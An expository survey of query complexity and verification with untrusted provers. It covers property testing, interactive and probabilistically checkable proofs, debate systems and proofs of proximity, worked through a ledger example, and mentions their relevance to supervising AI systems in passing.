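# Query complexity limits on what a judge who inspects few facts can verify

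## What it means to verify a claim by inspecting few facts

Query complexity, a part of theoretical computer science, is about how much of a large body of data someone must look at to answer a question about it. It counts only looks at the data, not computing time or memory. The subject matters most when looking takes a lot of time or effort and somebody who has seen more of the data offers to help. Gur and Rothblum (2013), in *Non-Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, describe a client who can look up any item in a massive dataset but cannot process all of it, and who hires a server that may cheat or make mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, raise the same concern about people who supervise AI systems, since human time is usually among the most expensive parts of the process.

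In the standard model, the facts are a string of n entries, each 0 or 1, and a claim is a function that assigns yes or no to every possible string. The judge (most papers say "verifier") knows n and the claim, but learns about the string only through queries. Each query reveals one entry, and the judge may choose the next query based on earlier answers. The query complexity of a claim is the smallest number of queries that suffices, in the worst case, to decide whether the claim holds. A prover is a party who knows more than the judge, argues for a claim and may lie.

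A good procedure needs two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim with good probability, whatever a dishonest prover does. The required probability is usually 2/3 in both cases. The exact number is unimportant because a judge who wants more confidence can repeat the procedure several times and take the majority verdict.

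### A ledger and four claims

Take a ledger of 1,048,576 yes-or-no entries, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The odd number is 2 to the power 20, so 20 bits are enough to name any position in it. Here are four claims about the ledger:

- some entry is 1;
- every entry is 0;
- at least 60% of the entries are 1, which means 629,146 or more;
- the number of 1s is even (computer scientists call this parity).

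A judge who works alone and wants certainty must read the entire ledger to decide each of these claims. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, show this for "some entry is 1" by imagining an adversary who makes up the ledger while the judge reads it. The adversary answers 0 to the first 1,048,575 queries, so the claim still depends on the last entry. The same answers work against "every entry is 0". Against the 60% claim, the adversary can answer 1 to the first 629,145 queries and 0 to the next 419,430, which also leaves the last entry to decide. For parity, the last entry decides whatever the earlier answers were. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, use algebra to prove the result for every threshold t. Deciding whether "at least t entries are 1" requires reading every entry, unless the claim is trivially true or false.

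A judge may need to inspect fewer entries if somebody has already found the right ones. A certificate is a set of entries whose values settle the claim whatever the rest of the ledger holds. For example, a single 1 is a certificate that some entry is 1. Certifying the 60% claim takes 629,146 entries that are all 1, and refuting it takes 419,431 entries that are all 0, because too few entries then remain to reach 60%.

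| Claim | Judge alone, for certainty | Certificate if true | Certificate if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some entry is 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Every entry is 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| At least 60% are 1 | 1,048,576 | 629,146 | 419,431 |
| The number of 1s is even | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Unlike these claims, some claims have a short certificate both when they are true and when they are false. Suppose two players take turns to go left or right, twenty moves in all, and a ledger records whether the first player wins each of the 1,048,576 possible games. To verify that the first player can force a win, a judge who is given her winning strategy needs to check only 1,024 final positions, because the strategy fixes her ten moves and leaves only the opponent's ten free. A winning strategy for the opponent refutes the claim with the same number of positions. Without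 a strategy, a judge who wants certainty and follows a fixed method must read the whole ledger in the worst case. Reading in a suitable randomised order reduces the expected number of entries read to about n to the power 0.75, where n is the number of entries in the ledger. The gap between 1,024 and 1,048,576 is the largest possible, because Buhrman and de Wolf show that a judge alone never needs more queries than the size of the largest certificate of truth times that of the largest certificate of falsehood, which here is 1,024 times 1,024.

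### Changing a single entry

With help from one prover, the judge can verify "some entry is 1" with a single query. The prover sends 20 bits that name a position, and the judge reads that entry. If the ledger contains no 1, the judge finds a 0 whichever position the prover names, and rejects the claim.

A judge who must never be wrong about the claim "every entry is 0" has to read every entry, even with a prover's help. Suppose the claim is true, the prover is honest, and the judge accepts without reading entry 500,000. Changing that entry to 1 makes the claim false, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages the honest prover would have sent about the original ledger. The judge then makes the same queries, gets the same answers and wrongly accepts. This holds however long the conversation is and whatever the judge asks. The same argument applies to the claim that the number of 1s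 is even, because changing any unread entry makes an even count odd.

Allowing the judge some error reduces the number of queries needed by a constant factor at most. *Quantum Proofs of Proximity* (Dall'Agnol, Gur and colleagues, 2021) gives the argument for parity with one prover and unlimited communication. If the judge makes q queries, the chance of reading a given entry, averaged over all n entries, is at most q/n, so some entry is read with probability at most q/n. Suppose this entry is changed, making the claim false, and a lying prover replays the honest messages. The judge's verdict can differ between the two ledgers only in runs that read the changed entry. Since the judge rejects the true claim with probability at most 1/3, it rejects the false one with probability at most 1/3 + q/n. It must reject the false claim with probability at least 2/3, so q must be at least n/3, which is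 349,526 entries of the ledger.

The same steps give the same figure for "every entry is 0", starting from the all-zero ledger. For the 60% claim, the argument starts from a ledger with exactly 629,146 ones and changes whichever 1 the judge is least likely to read, which gives a lower bound of 209,716 queries. Suppose a judge always accepts true claims and makes at most 1,000 queries. If a liar claims that every entry is 0 but puts a single 1 where the judge is least likely to look, the judge catches the lie less than one time in a thousand.

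The argument fails for "some entry is 1" because once the judge has read a 1, no change to an unread entry can make the claim false. A prover can tell the judge where to look, which helps when a few entries settle the question. When any of the other three claims is true, no small set of entries is enough for an exact verdict.

### Property testing

A judge who reads only a small part of the input therefore needs some promise about it, except in degenerate cases such as the claim "entry 7 is 1", as Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish (2020) observe in *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms*. The usual promise is that the facts either satisfy the claim or are far from satisfying it.

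A string is epsilon-far from a claim if more than a fraction epsilon of its entries would have to change to make the claim true. Some definitions use "at least" instead of "more than", which matters only when the fraction is exactly epsilon. In property testing, a tester accepts with probability at least 2/3 if the claim is true and rejects with probability at least 2/3 if the string is epsilon-far (Montanaro and de Wolf, 2013, *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing*). Either verdict is acceptable for a string in between, so acceptance is evidence that the claim is true or nearly true, but the judge cannot tell which.

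The judge can test the claim "every entry is 0" with far fewer looks than it would take to read the whole ledger. The judge reads k entries at random and rejects the claim if any of them is 1. A true claim always passes. If the ledger is ε-far, more than a fraction ε of its entries are 1s, so each look misses them with probability below 1 − ε, and all k looks miss with probability below (1 − ε)^k. That is less than e^(−εk), which falls to 1/3 when k is about 1.1/ε. With ε at 1%, a bad ledger holds at least 10,486 ones, and 110 looks are enough. Reducing the chance of missing such a ledger to one in a hundred takes 459 looks. These numbers don't depend on the size of the ledger, so 110 looks would also be enough for a billion entries.

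No cleverer method does much better. In *A basic lower bound for property testing*, Fischer (2024) proves that every non-trivial property needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/ε. The intuition was old, but Fischer knew of no published proof in full generality. Applied to the ledger, his proof extends the single-change argument to many changes. Suppose we start with an all-zero ledger and put a 1 in each of the 10,486 positions that the judge is least likely to read on it. A judge who makes q queries has at most about a q/100 chance of reading any of these positions. That chance must be at least 1/3 for the judge to treat the two ledgers differently enough, so q is at least 34. If ε is so small that it permits only a single wrong entry, the bound rises back to n/3.

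The 60% claim also becomes checkable with few looks, though the number needed grows faster as ε shrinks. At an ε of 1%, the judge has to tell a ledger with 60% ones from a ledger with fewer than 59%. The judge can sample entries and accept if at least 59.5% of them are 1s. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance of a wrong verdict after k samples is at most e^(−kε²/2), so about 2.2/ε² samples suffice. Here that is 21,973 looks, some two hundred times as many as for "every entry is 0" but still only 2% of the ledger.

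Testing does not help with parity, here the claim that the number of 1s is even. If the number is odd, changing any one entry makes it even, so every string is within one change of satisfying the claim. On the ledger, one change is less than a millionth of the entries. With epsilon at 1%, or at any other value that would save queries, no string is epsilon-far, so a tester has nothing to reject. A judge who accepts every ledger unread meets the definition but learns nothing. Montanaro and de Wolf point out the same problem with "some entry is 1", the negation of a claim that testing handles well. The relaxation is useful only when a nearly true claim is worth having, and "nearly even" has no useful meaning. Anyone who cares about parity has to get the exact answer or find another kind of help.

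### Who helps, and what counts as a cost

The judge can work in three settings, which differ in the number of provers. In the first, there is no prover, as with the testers above. In the second, a single untrusted prover argues for the claim. A relaxed version of this setting uses a proof of proximity, which convinces a judge who reads little that the facts are at least close to satisfying the claim. Proofs of proximity extend the interactive proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) of the 1980s and 1990s to small samples. In the third setting, two provers argue opposite sides. One is honest, but the judge does not know which. The procedure works if the honest prover can force the right verdict whatever the liar does.

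Adding an opposing prover can greatly reduce the number of queries a judge needs. With two provers, the judge can verify the exact claim "every entry is 0" with one query, because the prover who disputes it must name a position that holds a 1, and the judge reads that entry. With one prover, the same exact claim took 349,526 queries. Parity also needs few queries with two provers, though this is less obvious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n is enough for a very wide class of claims that includes parity.

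Comparing such numbers is risky, because results that seem to conflict often count different costs. There are three to keep apart: looks at the facts, bits read from the argument, and the work that the provers do. Gur and Rothblum give a scheme in which the difference is easy to see. The prover sends a complete copy of the ledger. The judge checks the claim against the copy, which takes no looks at the ledger itself, and then compares copy and ledger at random positions. If the ledger is epsilon-far from the claim, every copy that satisfies the claim differs from the ledger in more than a fraction epsilon of the entries, so at 1% the judge again needs only 110 looks. This works for any claim whatever, and it brings the 60% claim down from 21,973 looks to 110. But the judge has also read 1,048,576 bits of argument. (Nor does it rescue exact verdicts, since finding a single wrong entry in the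 copy takes on the order of n comparisons.)

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts every bit the judge reads, whether from the ledger or the argument, and by that measure the copying scheme is worse than reading the ledger with no help. The measure does not count the length of the transcript or the provers' effort. A judge can check a PCP by reading as few as three bits of the proof, which is consistent with a lower bound of n/3 because this judge reads the facts in full and samples only the proof. Gur and Rothblum classify one-message proof systems by whether the judge reads the facts in full or samples them, and by whether the judge reads the proof in full or samples it.

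A protocol may be useless if no real helper could do the honest prover's work, yet much of the older theory allows that prover unlimited computing power. Recent papers are stricter. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines its proofs of proximity with a prover who runs in polynomial time, which roughly means a time that stays feasible as the input grows, and a judge who runs in less time than reading the input would take. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) counts the honest prover's queries separately from the judge's, and calls a protocol "doubly sublinear" if both look at a share of the facts that shrinks toward zero as the input grows. These limits apply only to the honest prover, and soundness must still hold against a dishonest prover who has seen every fact and has unlimited computing power.

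A judge who makes few queries can still need a lot of computing time. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) defines query count and computing time separately. It notes that most non-trivial testers need time at least proportional to the logarithm of n, however few queries they make, because even reading the length of the input takes that long.

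## Proofs checked in a few places and the first competing provers, 1981 to 1998

In the early theorems about untrusted provers, the judge can read all the facts in the input but has only polynomial time to reason about them. As far as anyone knows, such a judge cannot work out alone who wins a large board game under perfect play, because the number of possible games grows exponentially with the size of the board. Between 1981 and 1998, theorists worked out how much more this judge could verify with help from different kinds of prover.

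### Two opposed players and the midpoint game

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), in *Alternation*, studied machines that branch in two ways. At an existential step, the machine accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance. At a universal step, it accepts only if every continuation does. This is equivalent to a game in which one player argues for the claim and picks the continuation at existential steps, while an opponent picks at universal steps. The claim is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. They proved that such machines can decide in polynomial time exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, restates the result with a referee. Two players with unlimited computing power argue for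 polynomially many rounds, and a polynomial-time referee reads the transcript and names the winner.

A computation that uses little memory can still run for a very long time. With S bits of memory, a machine can pass through 2 to the power S different states before repeating, and the judge has no time to replay them all. The players avoid this replay with a game about midpoints, which the University of Washington's *Lecture 29* describes as a dispute over a path.

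Suppose player one claims that a computation gets from its starting state to an accepting state in 2 to the power 20 (1,048,576) steps. A state is a full snapshot of the machine at one moment. Player one names the state at the halfway point, and player two picks which half to dispute. They then repeat this on the disputed half, and so on. The disputed stretch is 524,288 steps long after the first round, 262,144 after the second, and a single step after the twentieth. The judge checks whether the machine's rules allow that one step.

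If the claim is true, player one can name the computation's real state at each midpoint, and both halves are true in every round. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint player one names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. An honest player two picks a false half each time, so the single step left at the end breaks the computation's rules. The debate contains only twenty snapshots and twenty choices. A computation of 2 to the power S steps takes S rounds, each with a snapshot of about S bits, so the debate's length is proportional to S squared.

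The same game settles the parity claim about the ledger. Reading the ledger in order and keeping a running tally, "even so far" or "odd so far", takes 1,048,576 steps. Player one, who claims that the total is even, says what the tally was after 524,288 entries, and player two disputes one half. After twenty rounds they disagree about one entry. If player one has said that the tally was even before entry 700,001 and odd after it, the judge reads that entry and accepts if it is a 1. This takes one look at the ledger and 40 bits of argument, whereas a judge with a single prover needs at least 349,526 looks.

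An open debate cannot let the judge decide problems outside PSPACE. A computer can find out who would win by searching the tree of all possible debates one branch at a time, remembering only the current branch. Chandra and colleagues proved this direction too.

The judge's memory also matters. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2014), in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, consider a judge who reads the debate once from start to finish. If this judge tosses no coins and has only logarithmic memory, the judge can decide only the problems that a polynomial-time computer could solve without a debate. With polynomial time and a logarithmic number of coin tosses, a judge with logarithmic memory can again decide every problem in PSPACE.

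### One prover and random questions

Without an honest opponent, the judge could toss a coin to choose the disputed half. A liar can arrange for only one half to be false in every round, so the judge picks it with probability 1/2 each time. After 20 rounds, the judge reaches the false step with probability (1/2)^20, about one in a million, which is no better than checking a random step.

Researchers found a better way of asking random questions at the end of 1989. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, on 27 November Nisan had a protocol with several provers for problems that involve counting solutions; on 13 December Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had one with a single prover; and on 26 December Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that one prover with unlimited computing power can convince a coin-tossing, polynomial-time judge of exactly the claims in PSPACE.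 Drucker (2011), in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, describes this as a debate in which the opponent writes only random strings. The judge always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, which ten independent repetitions reduce to less than one in a thousand.

Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, present the proof as a randomised version of the midpoint game. To make the random questions effective, the prover makes claims about the values of polynomials modulo a large prime, instead of claims that are simply true or false. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree on at most d values of that variable. If the prover sends a wrong polynomial and the judge continues at a random value, the false claim becomes a true one only if the judge picks one of those d values. With degree 3 and a prime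 near one million, a lying prover escapes detection in a given round with probability of about three in a million. Over twenty rounds, the probability is at most about sixty in a million, whereas with coin tosses the liar escaped almost every time.

The proof that IP = PSPACE has to look inside the computation and rewrite its steps as polynomials. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that the equality fails relative to almost all black boxes.

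### Checking a written proof by reading a few bits

In Shamir's protocol, the judge still reads everything the prover sends. The PCP theorem of 1992 removed that requirement for claims in NP, the class of claims that, when true, have a short proof that a polynomial-time judge can check by reading it in full. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, credit the theorem to Arora and others and build on it. Every claim in NP has a proof format that lets the judge toss a number of coins proportional to log n and read a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. The judge always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2.

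An ordinary proof can go wrong in a single line, which a judge who reads a few random lines will probably miss. The new format therefore has to spread every error over much of the proof. Condon and colleagues use a simple encoding as one component. For twenty facts, each 0 or 1, the encoding is a table with one entry for each of the 1,048,576 possible subsets. An entry is 1 if its subset contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. Changing one fact changes the entry for every subset that includes it, which is half the table, or 524,288 entries.

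Changing several facts at once also alters exactly half the table. Suppose each subset that includes a particular changed fact is paired with the same subset without it. Exactly one subset in each pair contains an odd number of changed facts, so exactly one of the two entries changes. Comparing the encodings of two different sets of facts at one random place therefore reveals a difference half the time. Comparing them at ten random places misses the difference about once in a thousand tries.

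A liar could, of course, write a table that encodes no set of facts at all. The judge can guard against this with the linearity test. Write f(x) for the entry that belongs to subset x, and x+y for the subset of facts that are in x or in y but not in both. In a genuine encoding,

f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y),

where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The equation holds because any fact in both x and y enters the left side twice and cancels out. The judge picks x and y at random, reads the three entries and rejects the table if the equation fails.

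If the table differs from every genuine encoding in at least a fraction δ of its entries, the judge rejects it with probability at least δ. The proof uses one number for each genuine encoding, the fraction of entries on which the table agrees with it minus the fraction on which it disagrees. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of these numbers add up to 1, and that their cubes add up to the probability of passing the test minus the probability of failing it. Each number is at most 1 − 2δ, so each cube is at most 1 − 2δ times the corresponding square, and the cubes add up to at most 1 − 2δ. Since the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1, the probability of failing is at least δ.

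Suppose 10% of the table's entries would have to change to make it a genuine encoding. A judge who runs the test 22 times reads 66 entries and catches the liar with probability above 90%, whatever the size of the table. A table with a few wrong entries will often pass, so the judge should not trust any single entry. To find the right value for subset x, the judge picks a random y and adds f(y) and f(x+y). Each of these two positions is uniformly random, so if 1% of the table is wrong, the sum is right with probability at least 98%.

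This encoding is far too long for large inputs. For the ledger, the table would have 2 to the power 1,048,576 entries, a number with 315,653 digits. Condon and colleagues therefore first encode the facts as the values of a low-degree polynomial in several variables, then apply the parity table to each value separately. Since each value is short, the whole encoding has polynomial length.

If someone wrote out the full table for the ledger, the entry for the set of all positions would give the ledger's parity, and the judge could recover it by reading two entries. But the judge would also need to know that the table encodes this ledger and not a copy with one entry changed. A judge who has the ledger can pick a random subset of positions, compute its parity and compare the result with the table. If the table encodes any other ledger, the two parities differ half the time. Computing the subset's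 parity, however, requires reading about 524,288 ledger entries. The encoding magnifies an error in the prover's copy only for a judge who can compute the real ledger's encoding at the same place, and the PCP theorem does not count reading the input toward the judge's query limit.

### Two lawyers and a judge

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz returned to opposed provers at a cryptography conference in 1988, a year before Shamir's proof. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1990) compares the situation to a court where two lawyers know every detail of a case and the judge has little time. One lawyer wins if the judge learns the truth, but the judge does not know which one.

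The basic protocol uses a game whose winner is as hard to determine as any problem in PSPACE. The judge asks both provers whether White or Black wins from the starting position. If they agree, the judge accepts the answer, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, they play the game, each taking the side they said would win. The honest prover has chosen the winning side and plays it perfectly, so the liar loses. The method also works when only one of many provers is honest. The judge picks two who disagree, lets them play, discards the loser and repeats until the remaining provers agree.

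The title refers to a harder case, in which the judge has one honest adviser but an adversary tampers with most of the messages, and the judge cannot tell which are genuine. If a non-negligible share of the messages arrive intact, the judge can repeat each question until it has almost certainly received at least one correct answer. A wrong answer may come with moves that sabotage the right side, so the judge keeps a grid of game positions instead of a single game. Feige and colleagues showed that this method works for every problem in PSPACE, even without coin tosses.

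They also showed that the judge can verify nothing beyond PSPACE when all the provers hear everything and the liar sees the honest prover's message before replying in each round. If the honest prover instead sees the liar's message first, the judge can verify any claim, including claims that no computer can decide. The judge adds two one-bit messages, with 1 + 1 again counting as 0, and the honest prover picks the bit that makes the sum equal the correct answer.

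Earlier work left open whether the judge could go further by questioning the provers in private. *Making Games Short*, a 1997 paper by Feige and Kilian, gave an answer. A judge who asks each prover one private question and gets one answer from each can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many private rounds, the judge can decide exactly the problems in EXP, those solvable in exponential time. EXP includes all of PSPACE and, most theorists expect, more. In a public debate, a fixed number of turns reaches only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE. Private questions can therefore replace a great many public rounds. A prover who does not know what the judge has asked the other cannot fit its answer to the other's reply.

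Gutoski (2010) noted in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* that nobody yet knew the power of private games with a constant number of turns above two. Feigenbaum reports that the judge can decide every problem in NEXP if the prover who argues for the claim forgets earlier questions and answers while the opponent remembers them. NEXP is the class of claims with exponentially long proofs that can take exponential time to check. Forgetting helps the judge because a prover who cannot recall its earlier answers has trouble keeping a lie consistent.

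### Debates that the judge hardly reads

Condon and colleagues asked whether a judge with opposing provers could also get by with reading only a small part of what they say. Their illustration is a debate between two candidates, heard by a voter who is too busy to catch more than a few bits. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the judge tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a constant number of bits of the debate. If the claim is true, its defender can make the judge accept with certainty. If it is false, the opponent can keep the probability that the judge accepts it to at most 1/2.

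They built the format in two stages, starting with a judge who reads a few whole rounds. Suppose the players dispute who wins a game of n moves. If each round held a single move, the judge would learn almost nothing from four rounds. So in every round the player writes a tree of all the lines of play that the opponent has raised so far, with a reply to each. The judge reads each side's last tree. If both players have followed the format, the two trees share exactly one line of play. If that line runs to the end of the game, the judge sees who won.

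A player bound to lose must therefore keep the shared line from reaching the end. When the line stops short, the judge picks an earlier pair of consecutive rounds at random. The judge checks that each tree is part of the same player's final tree, and that the player defending the claim carried the shared line forward. In a game of n moves, a liar can carry the line forward honestly in at most n − 1 rounds without finishing the game, and the judge would detect a fault in any other round. In a debate of g rounds, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). For a game of 21 moves and a debate of 403 rounds, this bound is 10%, and the judge reads at most four rounds.

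The second stage cuts the reading from four rounds to a constant number of bits. The players encode their moves, and in one extra round the defender of the claim adds proofs, checkable by reading a few bits, that the first judge would have accepted. If the opponent writes moves that encode nothing, the defender may instead prove that the encoding is bad. That claim is in NP, so the PCP theorem applies to it. The defender must also copy the opponent's moves in encoded form, with proofs that let the judge compare the copy with the original at random places. Feigenbaum points out that the judge picks the right winner without looking at most of either player's moves.

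The main purpose of these debates was to show that some problems are hard even to approximate. In one example, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. Estimating, to within some constant factor, how many clauses the first player can guarantee to satisfy is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A follow-up, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1997), replaced one of the debaters with a player who moves at random. The judge still reads a constant number of bits and can still decide all of PSPACE, so the judge needs to read very little even of the conversation in Shamir's theorem.

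The debates were long because every round restated all earlier moves, which makes the length grow at least quadratically, and the later steps add more. Drucker estimated that the length would grow at least cubically even with the best PCPs available in 2011. He found a format whose length is nearly proportional to s, the size of the circuit that an ordinary judge would use to decide the debate after reading the whole debate. For a circuit of size one million, cubic growth gives a length of about 10^18, while Drucker's debate has a length of one million times a power of the logarithm of a million. The judge tosses about log s coins, plus a much smaller number, and still reads a constant number of bits.

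Drucker avoided the restating with codes designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. A player who answers honestly against a false claim can then make the whole transcript differ in a constant fraction of its bits from any transcript that would win for the liar. A judge who samples a few bits can detect a gap of that size. The provers still need unlimited computing power. No explicit construction of these codes was known at the time, so one debater has to propose a code and defend its quality in the debate.

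None of these results limits how much of the input the judge reads. Feigenbaum gives the referee and both players a common tape containing the whole input, and Condon and colleagues count only bits of the debate as queries. In the ledger example, their judge could read all 1,048,576 entries without using any queries, then look at a few bits of the debate. The judge could then find the parity by counting the 1s, so the debate would be unnecessary.

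## One untrusted prover and claims that need only be nearly true, 1998 to 2026

In the late 1990s, theorists began to count how many facts the judge inspects, as well as how many bits of the proof the judge reads. In *Fast approximate PCPs*, first presented in 1999, Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld imagined a client who sends a large computation to an unknown company over the internet and must decide whether to believe the answer. They noted that in earlier proof systems, the client must read the whole input just to decide where to check the proof. In their system, the client reads much less of the input and accepts an answer that is close to correct.

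One of their examples is a website owner who shows advertisers a list of the machines that have visited the site. The owner may have padded the list by repeating entries. To check, an advertiser picks a random position in the list, sends the owner the address at that position, and asks for its position. If every address occurs only once, the owner can always answer correctly. But suppose the list has a million entries and only 900,000 different addresses. The owner can be right about only one position for each address, so each question exposes the padding with probability at least 10%. If each extra entry repeats a different address, an advertiser who sampled the list without questioning the owner would need about 3,000 entries to expect one repeat.

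Ergün and colleagues gave similar protocols for other claims, such as that a set of items fits into a small number of bins. In most of these protocols, the judge's running time grows only as a power of log n. They assumed that the prover fixes every answer before hearing the first question. To enforce this over a network, they suggested leaving the proof with a trusted third party or using cryptography to bind the prover to it.

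### What the judge reads and what the judge samples

*Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2005) defined PCPs of proximity, in which the judge samples both the facts and a written proof, and samples from either count as queries. If the facts satisfy the claim, some proof makes the judge accept. If the facts are epsilon-far from satisfying it, the judge rejects with good probability whatever the proof contains.

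The table of subset parities from the older PCPs shows why this relaxation helps. Checking that such a table encodes exactly the right ledger takes about half a million looks, but checking that it encodes a ledger close to the real one takes far fewer. The judge picks a random ledger entry, recovers its encoded value by reading two places in the table, and compares that value with the real entry. If the encoded ledger differs from the real one in more than 1% of its entries, 110 comparisons reveal this about two times in three. The judge also has to run the linearity test on the table.

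Ben-Sasson and colleagues wanted these proofs mainly as a component for making ordinary PCPs shorter. They start with a judge who reads a moderate number of bits, then add a second proof that those bits are close to ones this judge would accept. Another judge can check the second proof by reading very few bits. The first proof must be robust, meaning that when the claim is false, the bits the first judge reads are usually far from any that judge would accept, not just wrong in one place. Dinur and Reingold independently arrived at the same kind of proof. In *Sound 3-query PCPPs are long* (2009), Ben-Sasson, Harsha and colleagues credit Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld, and also Szegedy, with a similar earlier idea.

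Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, replaced the written proof with a conversation. The judge reads every message in full but only samples the facts, so the messages must be short. The number of facts inspected, the communication and the judge's computing time should all grow more slowly than n. Because the prover answers live, nobody has to keep a long proof from being changed. Gur and Rothblum studied the version in which the prover sends one message and the judge sends none.

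| Proof system | Facts | Prover's argument |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | read in full | sampled |
| PCP of proximity | sampled | sampled |
| One-message proof of proximity | sampled | one short message, read in full |
| Interactive proof of proximity | sampled | short conversation, read in full |

Gur and Rothblum showed that one message from the prover can exponentially reduce how much the judge has to read compared with testing alone, and that a conversation can reduce it exponentially again. For example, the facts might be a table of values of a polynomial P(x, y), and the claim might be that the values with x and y both in a set H add up to zero. For suitable degrees of P, a judge working alone has to read nearly |H|² entries, where |H| is the size of H.

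With one message, the prover sends a polynomial g(x), which should equal the sum of P(x, y) over all y in H. The judge checks that g adds up to zero over H, picks a random value r, reads the |H| entries P(r, y) and compares their sum with g(r). A false g agrees with the correct one at only a few values of r, so the judge will probably notice. In a conversation, the prover can go on to send a polynomial for this smaller sum, and the judge then needs to read only one entry. (The judge must also test that the table really holds values of a low-degree polynomial, and correct for stray errors.)

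The gap widens as the sum gains variables. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) uses a sum of this kind for which a judge alone needs about n to the power 0.999 looks. A p-bit message from the prover reduces that number by a factor of about p. If the judge and prover can hold a conversation, both the number of looks and the amount of communication grow only as a power of log n.

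For a different claim, Dall'Agnol and colleagues report that a judge who receives a message of about log n bits can decide with a constant number of looks, while a judge working alone needs nearly n. They proved that no claim can have a much larger gap between testing alone and testing with a message this short.

### Splitting a count down to a single entry

Aaronson and colleagues give a simple protocol for checking counts, such as the claim that at least 60% of the ledger's 1,048,576 entries are 1.

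1. The prover states the total number of 1s. The judge rejects if it is below 629,146.
2. The judge secretly picks a random position in the ledger.
3. The prover states how many 1s there are in the left half and how many in the right half. The judge rejects if the two numbers do not add up to the total, or if either is impossible for a half of that size.
4. The judge tells the prover which half contains the secret position, and they repeat step 3 on that half.
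5. After 20 splits, one entry is left, with a stated value of 0 or 1. The judge reads the entry and rejects if the value is wrong.

If the claim is true, an honest prover always passes. Suppose instead that only 50% of the entries are 1 and a liar states a total of 629,146, which is too high by 104,858, or 10% of the ledger. The discrepancy of a stretch of the ledger is the stated count minus the true count, divided by the length of the stretch. It starts at 10% for the whole ledger.

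The liar can choose how to divide the overstatement between the halves, but has to do so before learning which half the judge will follow. Putting all of it in the left half makes the discrepancy 20% there and zero on the right. Dividing it equally makes the discrepancy 10% in both. In general, suppose the stretch has length L and the liar overstates its halves by a and b. The discrepancies of the halves are 2a/L and 2b/L, and the judge follows each half with probability 1/2. The expected discrepancy after the split is

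½ · (2a/L) + ½ · (2b/L) = (a + b)/L,

which is the discrepancy before the split. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* proves the same for halves of slightly unequal length, where the judge follows each half with probability proportional to its length. If the liar overstates one half and understates the other, the positive and negative discrepancies partly cancel in this average. Ignoring the signs, the expected size of the discrepancy can therefore grow, but it can never shrink.

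After 20 splits, the expected discrepancy is still 10%. The stretch is now a single entry, so its discrepancy is 1 if the liar has called a 0 a 1, 0 if the value is right, and −1 if the liar has called a 1 a 0. These can average 10% only if the value is wrong at least 10% of the time. If the liar gives numbers that do not add up, the judge rejects immediately. One run therefore catches the lie with probability at least 10%.

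The judge can repeat the procedure with a new secret position each time, always starting from the same stated total. The bound holds in each run whatever happened in the earlier ones, so a liar survives 44 runs with probability at most 0.9 to the power 44, which is just under 1%, and the judge reads at most 44 entries. If the prover sends only the left-hand count at each split and the judge finds the other by subtraction, one run takes about 230 bits of communication and 44 runs take about 10,000. If the prover instead copied out the whole ledger, the judge would still need to read 44 entries, but the communication would exceed a million bits. A judge who sampled the ledger alone, and accepted if at least 55% of the sample were 1s, would need to read about 550 entries for the same confidence.

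The advantage of having a prover grows as the discrepancy gets smaller. To catch a 1% discrepancy with the same confidence, the judge needs 459 runs with the prover, compared with roughly 50,000 looks alone.

Following a random half failed in the midpoint game, but it works here because a liar cannot fit an error of 10% of the ledger into a single step. This protocol also fails for parity, since the liar has to change the count by only one.

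The honest prover has to read the whole ledger to give the right counts. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* avoids this by sampling first. The judge sends a short random seed that specifies a sample of about 1/ε² positions, the prover states the count for the sample, and the two then run a count protocol on the sample alone. The judge reads about 1/ε positions and the honest prover about 1/ε², and the paper proves that both numbers are optimal up to a constant factor. The two exchange about 1/ε bits, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term proportional to log n. Reading fewer positions matters when each one takes substantial resources for the prover too, as in audits of AI models.

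### From a shallow circuit to the values of a polynomial

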